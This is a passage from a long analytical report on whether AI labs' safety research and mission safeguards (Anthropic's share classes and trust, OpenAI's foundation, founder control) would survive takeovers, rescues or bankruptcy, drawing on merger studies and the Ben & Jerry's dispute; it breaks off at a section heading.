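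Drug mergers show a similar split between improving existing products and discovering new ones. Bonaimé and Wang (2022), in *Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation*, found that mergers led to more innovation in labelling and manufacturing but not to more approvals of new drugs. However, *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation*, which the consultancy Cornerstone Research has publicised, reports a large positive association between mergers and drug launches. Launches matter more to patients than patents do, but the association could exist because buyers chose firms whose drugs were nearly ready.

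The best evidence in favour of consolidation comes from much earlier, between 1895 and 1904, when more than 2,600 American firms combined into giants such as U.S. Steel. A depression from 1893 to 1897 had set off price wars, and the courts had outlawed cartels but not mergers. Firms therefore merged to control prices, with little thought for research, which makes the episode a fairly clean test of how size affects innovation.

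*Factories of Ideas* (Creanza, 2025) found that merged firms which already held patents went on to produce about four times as many patents as before, and about six times as many breakthroughs, meaning patents that were both original and influential. This was mainly because merged firms set up research laboratories, and inventors became more productive when they joined a firm that had one. Creanza estimates that the mergers raised the number of breakthroughs across American industry between 1905 and 1940 by 13 per cent, with a gain of about 30 per cent in science-based fields such as chemistry and electronics and a loss of nearly 7 per cent in other fields.

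This is a serious counterexample, because the mergers followed a depression and helped the riskiest research most. But much of the gain came from creating laboratories in companies that had done little research before. Google and Microsoft already have laboratories, so they would not gain in this way from buying a safety-focused lab, though a buyer from outside the industry might.

Haucap and Stiebale's review helps reconcile these results. Most studies of mergers between direct competitors find large falls in innovation, especially in research-intensive industries with few firms. The studies that find gains usually include many purchases across borders or industries, where the buyer brings something the target lacked. Seru's results don't fit this pattern well, since he found that innovation fell after purchases by conglomerates.

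### What a shortage of money does

A downturn can reduce research without any merger. Ornaghi's working paper includes a simple model of how much a profit-seeking firm should spend on it:

best research spending = (a × v × k ÷ c)^(1 ÷ (1 − a))

Here v is the revenue the firm expects from a patent, k combines its existing knowledge with its odds of success, and c is the cost of each dollar it spends. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly patents respond to extra spending. If the firm can pay from its own profits, c is 1. With outside money c is higher, partly because investors know less about the research than the firm does and can't be sure how it will use their money.

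The best level of research spending is sensitive to c. If a is one half and outside finance raises the cost of a dollar to $1.20, that level falls by 31 per cent. A takeover can also raise c, because a buyer that spends its own cash on the purchase may have to borrow for research afterwards.

The model also shows why safety research is in a weak position. When v is close to zero, the best level of spending is also close to zero, however cheap money is. A firm that pays for such research must have another reason, such as its stated purpose, its reputation or the law. When money is short, whether the firm keeps paying depends on how strong that reason is.

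The Great Depression is the best-studied example of a financial shock to research. American banks were mostly local, so inventors' access to credit depended partly on where they lived. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) uses this to compare harder-hit areas with less affected ones. In the harder-hit areas, patenting by independent inventors fell sharply and stayed low, mostly because they had lost access to finance. Young and inexperienced inventors suffered most. Large firms patented more, and the increase was greatest among young and inexperienced inventors. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis* adds that independent inventors' patents plunged across the country in the 1930s and never recovered.

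The loss was smaller than this suggests. In *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of the study, Babina and colleagues found no visible fall in the total citations later received by patents from these areas. The patents that disappeared were mostly minor, and some inventors moved into firms, where their work had more impact in the long run.

The nearest equivalents in AI safety are non-profits, academics and small labs without revenue. If a crash cut off their funding, many would probably look for jobs at large AI companies, and the field might keep most of its best technical ideas. But while an inventor who joined a large firm in the 1930s could keep inventing, a researcher who tests a company's models and publishes the failures can't do the same job as an employee of that company. Patent and citation counts wouldn't show this loss.

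### Companies' retreat from science

Companies also cut back on science in good times. Creanza cites Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), who document a decline in corporate science over recent decades. Development, the work of turning an idea into a product, rose from 62 per cent of American firms' research and development spending in 1958 to nearly 80 per cent for most of this century, according to Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022). The amount spent on research may still have grown, since total spending could have risen faster than research's share fell.

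This trend matters for safety research because its results mostly appear in papers, not patents. A company can patent an idea to stop competitors from using it, whereas publishing it only in a paper lets them use it. A buyer that wants a return on its research therefore has a reason to protect patentable work first, so the patent studies may understate the effect of a takeover on a safety team. Safety papers do benefit companies, though, by helping them recruit and gain credibility with regulators. DeepMind has kept publishing them under Google, even after tightening its publication rules.

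A similar study of AI takeovers would have to measure papers, departures and computing power instead of patents. It would also need several years of data. Kapoor and Lim followed their inventors for five years, and the wave of licence-and-hire deals began only in 2024.

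## What legal safeguards protect a lab's mission, and who can remove them?

Most of the companies in those studies were ordinary businesses whose owners could sell to the highest bidder. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to limit that freedom. Each is a public benefit corporation in which mission guardians choose most or all of the directors. Investors do not choose these guardians, who can override investors to protect the company's stated purpose. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no at such a company when safety and profit conflict. In a takeover, much of the answer depends on the form of the deal.

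### What the law asks of directors

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding charter. The statute doesn't give any of these a fixed weight. Almost any honest compromise would pass, because a director meets the duty by making an informed decision, free of conflicts of interest, that a person of sound judgement could approve.

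Public benefit corporation status therefore protects directors who favour safety more than it compels the others to do so. They can put safety ahead of shareholder value without losing a lawsuit to investors, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, points out. When selling control of the company, they can also weigh a bidder's plans for safety research against its price, whereas directors of an ordinary Delaware company must generally seek the best price they can reasonably get. But they are not obliged to accept a lower bid for the sake of safety.

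Only shareholders, not users, employees or the general public, can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. Those who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing made such a lawsuit far easier to bring, because it lowered the threshold from 2 per cent of the company, worth about $22 billion at the listing price, to $2 million, or roughly 24,000 shares. But the shareholder would have to want more caution than the board does, and few people buy shares for that reason. Directors rarely risk paying damages for a poor balance, so a court could help most by blocking a deal.

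A company can also rewrite its purpose. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's old charters and found that the company promised in 2021 to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Both wordings are broad enough to cover a sale to a richer company.

A company used to need the approval of two-thirds of its voting shares to give up benefit corporation status. Since 2020 it has needed only a proposal from the directors and a simple majority of the voting shares, unless its charter requires more. The same majority can merge the company into an ordinary one. xAI, which began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law, had dropped the status by May 2024. The public found out more than a year later, when CNBC reported it.

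### Anthropic's five classes of shares

A shareholder with most of the votes can easily undo this kind of protection, so Anthropic has separated votes from ownership. Its shares come in five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Together, 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
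| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders' majority was new, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve it before the listing. Issuing more shares cannot dilute the Class F vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still have a say in that vote. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders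 at the company has stayed below three for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave.

As long as the founders agree, nobody can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market. An outsider who bought every Class A and Class N share, for more than $1 trillion, would have 49.9 per cent of the general vote and could not elect any directors. If Amazon and Google sold their combined 28 per cent to an unrelated firm, the shares would gain votes, but the buyer would have only about 14 per cent of the general vote, or slightly more, because all Class A holders share the 49.9 per cent.

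The trust is separate from the board. Zinner reports that it has five seats, and that trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves. The four current trustees are the chair, Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; the national security specialist Richard Fontaine; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

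*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main addition to the basic public benefit form. Anthropic meant it for extreme events. The trustees might, for example, ensure that managers had good reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to market. But they have no authority of their own over model releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that under Anthropic's filing they have no power over strategy or daily management. They can advise and choose the directors who supervise the managers.

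### The seat that employees can decide

The trust controls four of the seven board seats, but the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve its choice for one of them, the "designated" director, or its decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision, 凤凰网 reports. The Class E shares appear to exist for votes of this kind.

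In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders can each count on choosing three directors. Employees could decide whether the trust also gets its choice for the seventh. The founders can also influence whether a dispute arises, because Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. KSL's Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq usually expects independent directors to fill that committee but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one of these companies.

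If a candidate were rejected, the seat could stay empty and the board could split three against three. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force in September 2026. If that rule survived the listing, an empty seat would help Dario Amodei, the chief executive, unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. One of the trust's seats was empty for months after Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the board still had a vacancy in late October.

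Employees may be a strong safeguard, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, when their jobs and shares were at stake. Anthropic's employees might likewise back a takeover that promised to save their jobs.

### Who could sell Anthropic

The table below applies Delaware's ordinary rules to these shares. A charter can require more approvals but cannot remove those in the first two rows.

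| Deal | Directors | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Merger into a larger firm | A majority must approve | A majority of the general vote, which the founders have |
| Sale of substantially all assets | A majority must approve | The same |
| End of public benefit status | A majority must propose it | The same |
| Non-exclusive licence to a model | Board or managers | No vote |
| Another firm hires the staff | No approval needed | No vote |

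A merger needs the approval of the founders and at least four directors. The founders can block it even if all four of the trust's directors favour it. To approve it, the founders need only one of the trust's directors to join the three they elect.

Unless the charter gives the trust a separate veto, the founders, one director and a majority of employees could together sell the company against the trustees' wishes. According to Anthropic, the trust's Class T share has no vote of its own on a merger, because it carries no votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The designated director is the obvious candidate to join the founders and employees, because the trust might be unable to dismiss that person. The nominating committee could refuse to approve the removal, and employees could back the committee.

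loops reports that the September charter required Anthropic to notify the trustees before it transferred a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changed hands. The notice would give the trustees time to replace any of their other three directors who supported such a deal.

A merger could also endanger the trust. Delaware law ordinarily gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its rights, so the trust could veto an amendment that abolished its seats. But in a 1989 case involving Warner Communications, a Delaware court held that the right to vote on amendments does not automatically cover a merger with the same effect. Companies have since learned to mention mergers explicitly in the voting clause. The trust's protection in a takeover may depend on whether Anthropic's clause does so.

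The safeguards are weakest in the last two rows. A licence-and-hire deal like Nvidia's with Poolside would probably not count as a sale of substantially all assets. The trust's directors could oppose the licence if managers brought it to the board, but neither the directors nor the founders could forbid employees to change jobs.

### Could shareholders abolish the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Press reports before the listing put the threshold at 85 per cent of voting power.

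In Anthropic's September charter, loops found no clause that let shareholders override the trust. The Class T share could be converted into an ordinary one only with the trustees' consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The power to dissolve the trust was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The October filing gave employees a role, and Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. That is quite different from requiring the support of 85 per cent of shareholders. Class E shares have no part in the general vote, so a rule based on them could leave outside investors with no say. It is safest to treat the 85 per cent figure as the pre-listing rule, which may no longer apply.

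Suppose, though, that a percentage of the general vote still applies. The founders start with 50.1 per cent, and Class A supplies whatever else they need:

share of Class A votes needed = (required vote − 50.1) ÷ 49.9

| Required vote | Share of Class A that must join the founders |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | None |
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg, or nearly 1.7 billion together. Anthropic has about 13.2 billion shares in total. If all of Amazon's and Google's shares are Class N, at most 9.5 billion are Class A, and the founders own at least 18 per cent of those. To reach 85 per cent of the general vote, they would then need about 63 per cent of the remaining Class A votes.

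On Mowshowitz's reading, outside investors could not remove the safeguards under either rule without the founders. They can never cast more than 49.9 per cent of a general vote. Even if the founders were deadlocked and the Class F share followed the Class A vote, outsiders would have at most 82 per cent of Class A, three points short of the 85 per cent needed. That margin will not last, because the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

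Once the Class F share disappears, Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers because a buyer cannot replace all the directors at once. The trust would keep its four seats, and its share has no expiry date. If somebody outside the trust obtained that share, they would choose most of the directors, who would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

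### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI's charity gave up its old form of control in October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also kept special shares that let it appoint all of the company's directors and remove them at any time.

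On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more power over its company's board than Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors. Under Delaware law a merger needs the directors' approval as well as a shareholder vote, so the foundation could stop one by dismissing the directors who supported it. It could not rely on its ordinary shares to stop a merger, because the other owners had 74 per cent at the time of the restructuring, enough to win an ordinary shareholder vote without the foundation.

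The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the power to challenge the restructuring because a charity's assets were at stake. They agreed not to oppose it in return for several commitments:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model.
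- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, must not also be directors of the company.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The first commitment goes well beyond Delaware's duty to balance interests, but someone has to decide which questions concern safety. Whether to release a model that could help make a weapon is clearly a safety question. But the directors could treat the sale of the company as a financial matter, even though the new owner might make every later decision about safety.

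The second commitment matters most for release authority. OpenAI had already announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch, but a company can reverse its own announcement. Breaking a commitment to two attorneys general would risk legal action, and unlike Anthropic's shareholders, these officials can act without owning shares.

OpenAI's terms with the two attorneys general are not known to forbid a sale. They give both officials advance warning and grounds to object, which is useful if those in office want to act. Both are elected, and their successors may care less. A future owner of OpenAI could ask them to drop the terms, as X has asked the FTC to scrap Twitter's 2022 order.

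Jesse Fried, a corporate law scholar, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's current directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He doubts they will do anything drastic soon. Altman selected the current board, and nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. But Fried thinks such arrangements have to work for decades, under successors who may be less friendly to the business.

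The overlap between the boards of OpenAI's foundation and company reassures Fried in the short term, but it is a weakness for safety. A foundation director who wanted to overrule the company would mostly be overruling decisions the same people had made as company directors. Anthropic's trustees are not its directors, so they can judge the board's work with more distance, but they also know less about it. Critics have pointed out that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, though Fried considers the change less important than it looks.

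### Labs that rely on one person

Safe Superintelligence has announced no trust, foundation or other body that could overrule its owners. Sutskever's refusal to sell to Meta was an effective safeguard, but it depended on his wishes and on his having enough money to say no. If he changed his mind or left, there would be no mission guardian to refuse the next offer.

Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation with unusually strong founder control. According to press reports from 2025, her vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined, and the founding team's shares carry 100 times the usual number of votes. A buyer would therefore need her approval. Rivals still hired some of her co-founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI the following January.

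A small lab needs five classes of shares, or something like them, to give its investors and employees any assurance about what happens once its founder no longer wants it to stay independent. Until then, it may not need them to stay independent.

### The dispute over founder control

Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The case for this is that they left OpenAI to build a lab more to their liking, know the technology better than any trustee, and can ignore shareholders who want faster growth. Popular AI accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from pressure for quick returns. Safety research needs that protection more than most research does because it earns little directly.

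Founder control is also common and does not seem to put investors off. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in such technology companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't measure effects on safety. They also don't show that founders' extra votes caused the higher returns, because strong founders may be able to demand those votes when their companies are already promising.

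Large investors have opposed such arrangements for years because they leave ordinary shareholders unable to remove bad managers. Anthropic warned buyers of its Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Popular AI objects on behalf of users, who will live for years with a small group's judgements about safety, access and acceptable uses. Users who disagree can stop using Claude, but they have no vote to remove the founders.

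When a lab is in trouble, the danger is that its founders may sincerely conclude that selling is best for the mission. Four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct the Class F vote, and they could decide that a rich parent company would let the research continue, while staying independent would mean falling behind less careful rivals. DeepMind's founders also cared about safety, and they sold to a company that could give them cash and computing power.

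## Would those safeguards survive a rescue or a bankruptcy?

DeepMind's founders sold when they could still turn a buyer down. A lab running out of money has less choice, and people with no attachment to its mission gain influence over its future. In a rescue outside court, most of that influence goes to the investor providing the new money. In a merger it goes to the buyer, and in a bankruptcy it goes to the creditors and a judge.

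### New money with conditions

A rescuer cannot rewrite a lab's charter without the consent of the directors, the shareholders and usually the trust or foundation. But it can withhold its money until they all agree. Those responsible for protecting the mission must then either give up some of their power or let the lab close, and they may well decide that weaker safeguards serve the mission better than bankruptcy would.

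OpenAI faced this kind of demand even during a boom. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on OpenAI lifting the cap on investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to go further and make its charity a large shareholder without control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that the charity keep control, but OpenAI still removed the cap.

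The attorneys general may have to defend that control again. In the Fortune article *Harvard Law*, Gioino (2026) quotes Jesse Fried as saying that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to list shares at a reasonable price.

A rescuer could lend the lab money and take the model weights as security without changing the charter. If the lab missed a payment, the lender could seize the weights and sell them. Delaware law doesn't require a shareholder vote on the loan or the seizure unless the charter does, so guardians who can block a merger might be unable to block either.

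### What a merger does to special shares

A merger agreement usually converts the old company's shares into cash or shares in the buyer. The old shares then cease to exist, including any that let a trust elect directors, so the trustees would lose that power unless the buyer had agreed to a similar arrangement.

Guardians therefore have to use their power before the deal closes. OpenAI's foundation can veto a merger or the sale of important assets, according to Fried and Reiter. The charter in force before Anthropic's listing entitled its trust to only five days' notice before certain major transactions, which is too short to find another bidder.

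### What happens in bankruptcy

Large American companies that cannot pay their debts usually file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets the directors keep running the company under a judge's supervision. Chapter 11 would be especially attractive to an AI lab because the lab could cancel contracts it no longer wanted. If it had promised to buy computing power for another ten years, it could cancel the agreement and leave the supplier with only a claim for damages. The lab would pay that claim at the same rate as its other unsecured debts, perhaps a few cents on the dollar. But the claim could also make the supplier one of the lab's largest creditors, with considerable influence over what happened next.

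The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that directors of a company close to insolvency still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors can sue the directors on its behalf, because creditors bear the loss if the directors waste its money. The directors may still try in good faith to save the business.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must also keep balancing profit against the public benefit, since Delaware's statute has no exception for insolvency. Creditors cannot sue over that balance, so a creditor who thought an insolvent lab was spending too much on safety research would have to argue that the directors were acting in bad faith or wasting money.

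After a bankruptcy filing, the directors manage the company's property mainly for its creditors, and the judge expects them to get as much for it as they reasonably can.

The directors of a bankrupt lab can sell the whole business under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. They propose a sale, notify the creditors and usually hold an auction, and the judge approves the result if there is a sound business reason for it. Shareholders do not ordinarily vote, so the lab's founders and its trust could not block the sale as they could a merger. A lender with security over the assets can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, which would give a cloud company that had lent to the lab an advantage over other bidders.

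The lab could instead reorganise and stay in business. Creditors often become the new owners in a reorganisation, and the court can cancel the old shares, including the trust's. The Code requires the new charter to ban non-voting shares and to divide votes appropriately among the classes of voting shares. The company's method of choosing directors must also be consistent with the interests of creditors and shareholders, and with public policy. The trustees could argue that public policy favours keeping them in place, but the creditors would have little reason to let people with no money at stake choose most of the board.

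At least one public benefit corporation has been through Chapter 11 bankruptcy. AppHarvest grew vegetables in greenhouses in Kentucky, and its stated aims included improving the lives of people in Appalachia. It filed in July 2023, sold its greenhouses and went out of business. The case does not seem to have produced a ruling on how to weigh a company's public purpose against its creditors' claims.

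Charities have more protection. The Bankruptcy Code lets a charity transfer property only as charity law allows. In 1997, a federal court in New Jersey let a charitable hospital's directors consider its public mission as well as the price when they chose a buyer. These rules would cover the property of OpenAI's foundation, but not that of the company that builds the models.

Congress has also protected customers' personal data. If a bankrupt company wants to sell data in a way its privacy policy forbade, an independent ombudsman advises the judge on the sale, but no similar official represents a safety team.

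### Two bids for an insolvent lab

Suppose a lab owes $3 billion to a cloud company, which has security over all the lab's assets, and $7 billion to unsecured creditors. A mission trust elects most of the lab's directors. Bidder A offers $6 billion in cash with no conditions. Bidder B offers $5 billion and promises to keep the 80-person safety team for five years and give it a tenth of the lab's computing power.

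The cloud company gets its money first, and the other creditors share what remains:

recovery per dollar = (price − secured debt) ÷ unsecured debt

The table ignores legal costs. Its last two rows show what would happen if the lab owed only $4 billion in total.

| | Bid A: $6 billion | Bid B: $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Owes $10 billion: unsecured creditors get | 43 cents per dollar | 29 cents per dollar |
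| Owes $10 billion: shareholders get | Nothing | Nothing |
| Owes $4 billion: creditors get | Full payment | Full payment |
| Owes $4 billion: shareholders get | $2 billion | $1 billion |

If the lab owes $10 billion, keeping the safety team costs the unsecured creditors $1 billion. The directors could still recommend Bid B, and a judge normally respects the choice of directors who have no personal stake. But the unsecured creditors' committee would object, and the directors would need a reason that mattered to the creditors. The lab's public purpose alone would probably not be enough. The trust could try to replace directors who favoured Bid A, since shareholders can usually still elect directors during a bankruptcy. A judge can block the replacement if a new board would put the creditors' recovery at risk.

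Bid B could still win on financial grounds. Suppose Bid A comes from a large competitor, and competition authorities need a year to review it while the lab loses $100 million a month. The delay would reduce Bid A's value to $4.8 billion, and unsecured creditors would get 26 cents per dollar, compared with 29 cents from Bid B. Alternatively, a foundation or government that wanted to keep the team together could add $1 billion to Bid B, which would leave the creditors no worse off than under Bid A.

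If the lab owes only $4 billion, both bids pay the creditors in full, and only the shareholders lose money if the board chooses Bid B. Directors of a public benefit corporation may legally make that choice. A board that wants to protect its safety team therefore has a strong reason to sell early, while the lab is still worth more than it owes.

If Bid B won, someone would also have to hold the buyer to its promise. The old lab would have no business after the sale, and its remaining money would go to creditors. The directors could ask the judge to write the promise into the sale order and name the trust as a party that can enforce it.

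### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

A company that sells before it runs out of money can bargain for more than a promise about staff. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's did so in 2000. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had used the company to campaign for social causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods company Unilever offered $43.60 a share and outbid a group that included Cohen, according to *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025).

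Unilever agreed to an unusual board for its new subsidiary. Independent directors held nine of the eleven seats and chose their own successors, and only a majority of the other independent directors could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that would damage the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The agreement provided no way to settle disputes over decisions that involved both the mission and the business.

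For about twenty years, the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors say Unilever dropped the plan after they objected that it went against the social mission. The company also continued to campaign on subjects such as climate change and same-sex marriage.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board, then led by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Israeli law bars companies from refusing to sell in a place because of its location, so the Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not stop supplying the settlements. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever investments, and Zinger sued.

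Unilever overrode the board in June 2022 by settling with Zinger and giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever, failed to get an injunction and settled that December. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements about Gaza and withholding payments promised in the settlement. Unilever denied censoring the company. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the trustees had resisted an audit.

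In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. According to Fried and Reiter, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years they had already served. That removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

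On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's lawsuit and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He ruled that the 2000 agreement did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missed payments.

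Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its foundation. *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen said the company had appointed the three improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that their experience includes civil rights and environmental justice. The board may therefore go on campaigning, but its new directors were appointed by the company whose owner they are supposed to check.

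The dispute continues. In July the foundation warned that it might be unable to operate without new money, and Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. In September Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*).

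The 2000 agreement had a gap that any lab negotiating a sale could repeat. It entitled Ben & Jerry's to seek an injunction if Unilever broke its terms. But Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's, and Castel ruled that the independent directors could not use that right on the company's behalf. Van den Hoek had warned before the ruling that a buyer who makes such promises is in effect contracting with itself. A lab's guardians would need the right to sue in their own name and legal funding that the buyer could not cut off.

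### Do mission guardians do more harm than good?

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little, because nobody can dismiss them and they gain nothing financially from achieving their mission. At worst, guardians cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming investors and bringing about the opposite of what they wanted. The more common criticism is that guardians are too weak to resist investors.

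Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. Zinger's licence was due to expire, but after the board tried to end it, he received permanent rights. Their second example is OpenAI's 2023 crisis, which they think began at least partly over safety. It ended with Altman back in charge, and some safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies.

Fried and Reiter prefer guardians whom a large enough majority of investors can remove, as Anthropic's trust arrangements allowed when they wrote. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect the threat of it to stop guardians from acting unreasonably. They also expect investors to be reluctant to use it if humanity really were in danger. But they doubt that guardians at one or two companies do the public much good, because competitors would take up any profitable project those companies gave up.

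The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company had also published disappointing results. Its chief executive announced his departure the following year, after an activist investor joined the board and the company's bid for GSK's consumer health business failed.

The damage to the mission is clearer, but it may support the opposite conclusion. Unilever gave Zinger permanent rights, which it could do because the board had no control over operations. If the board had been stronger, his licence might have expired. A kill switch would have helped Unilever get rid of the directors sooner without helping the directors achieve what they wanted.

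The board's first twenty years also count in its favour. Fried and Reiter accept that the arrangement worked tolerably in that time, and van den Hoek found that control of the board seats protected the mission far better than vetoes, contractual promises or a mission statement did. For an AI lab, a safeguard that lasted that long might cover the years its founders worry about most. But van den Hoek attributes the long peace more to luck than to good design. She also expected the independent board to survive the separation from Unilever, yet Magnum left it with no independent directors within weeks.

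A kill switch would endanger a lab's mission most in a financial crisis, when investors facing heavy losses would have a strong reason to remove trustees who opposed a lucrative sale. Fried and Reiter concede that the switch makes guardians less able to pursue their mission, and say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors cannot remove.

The evidence is also thin. Gioino points out that the sample is three firms, one of which, Anthropic, has never been tested. OpenAI inherited its guardians from its years as a charity rather than choosing them as a way to run a business. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. None of the three companies was close to insolvency while its guardians were in place, so their history is little guide to how guardians would behave when a lab could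 not pay its debts.

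## Do published safety frameworks and voluntary commitments bind a buyer?

Most large developers have promised, either in a safety framework or in pledges to governments, to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. Many of these promises hardly bind the company that made them, let alone a buyer. In principle, a promise that did bind a buyer could outlast the protection of mission guardians, which ends when they lose their seats.

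### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets thresholds, or danger levels, for AI models. A model reaches one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to filter requests and answers, check who gets exemptions, and protect the model weights from theft. A model reaches another threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

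Under the policy, Anthropic's staff write a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risks are acceptable. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the danger anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

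All of these people hold posts that a buyer could fill or abolish. Version 3.0 has no provision for a sale of the company.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

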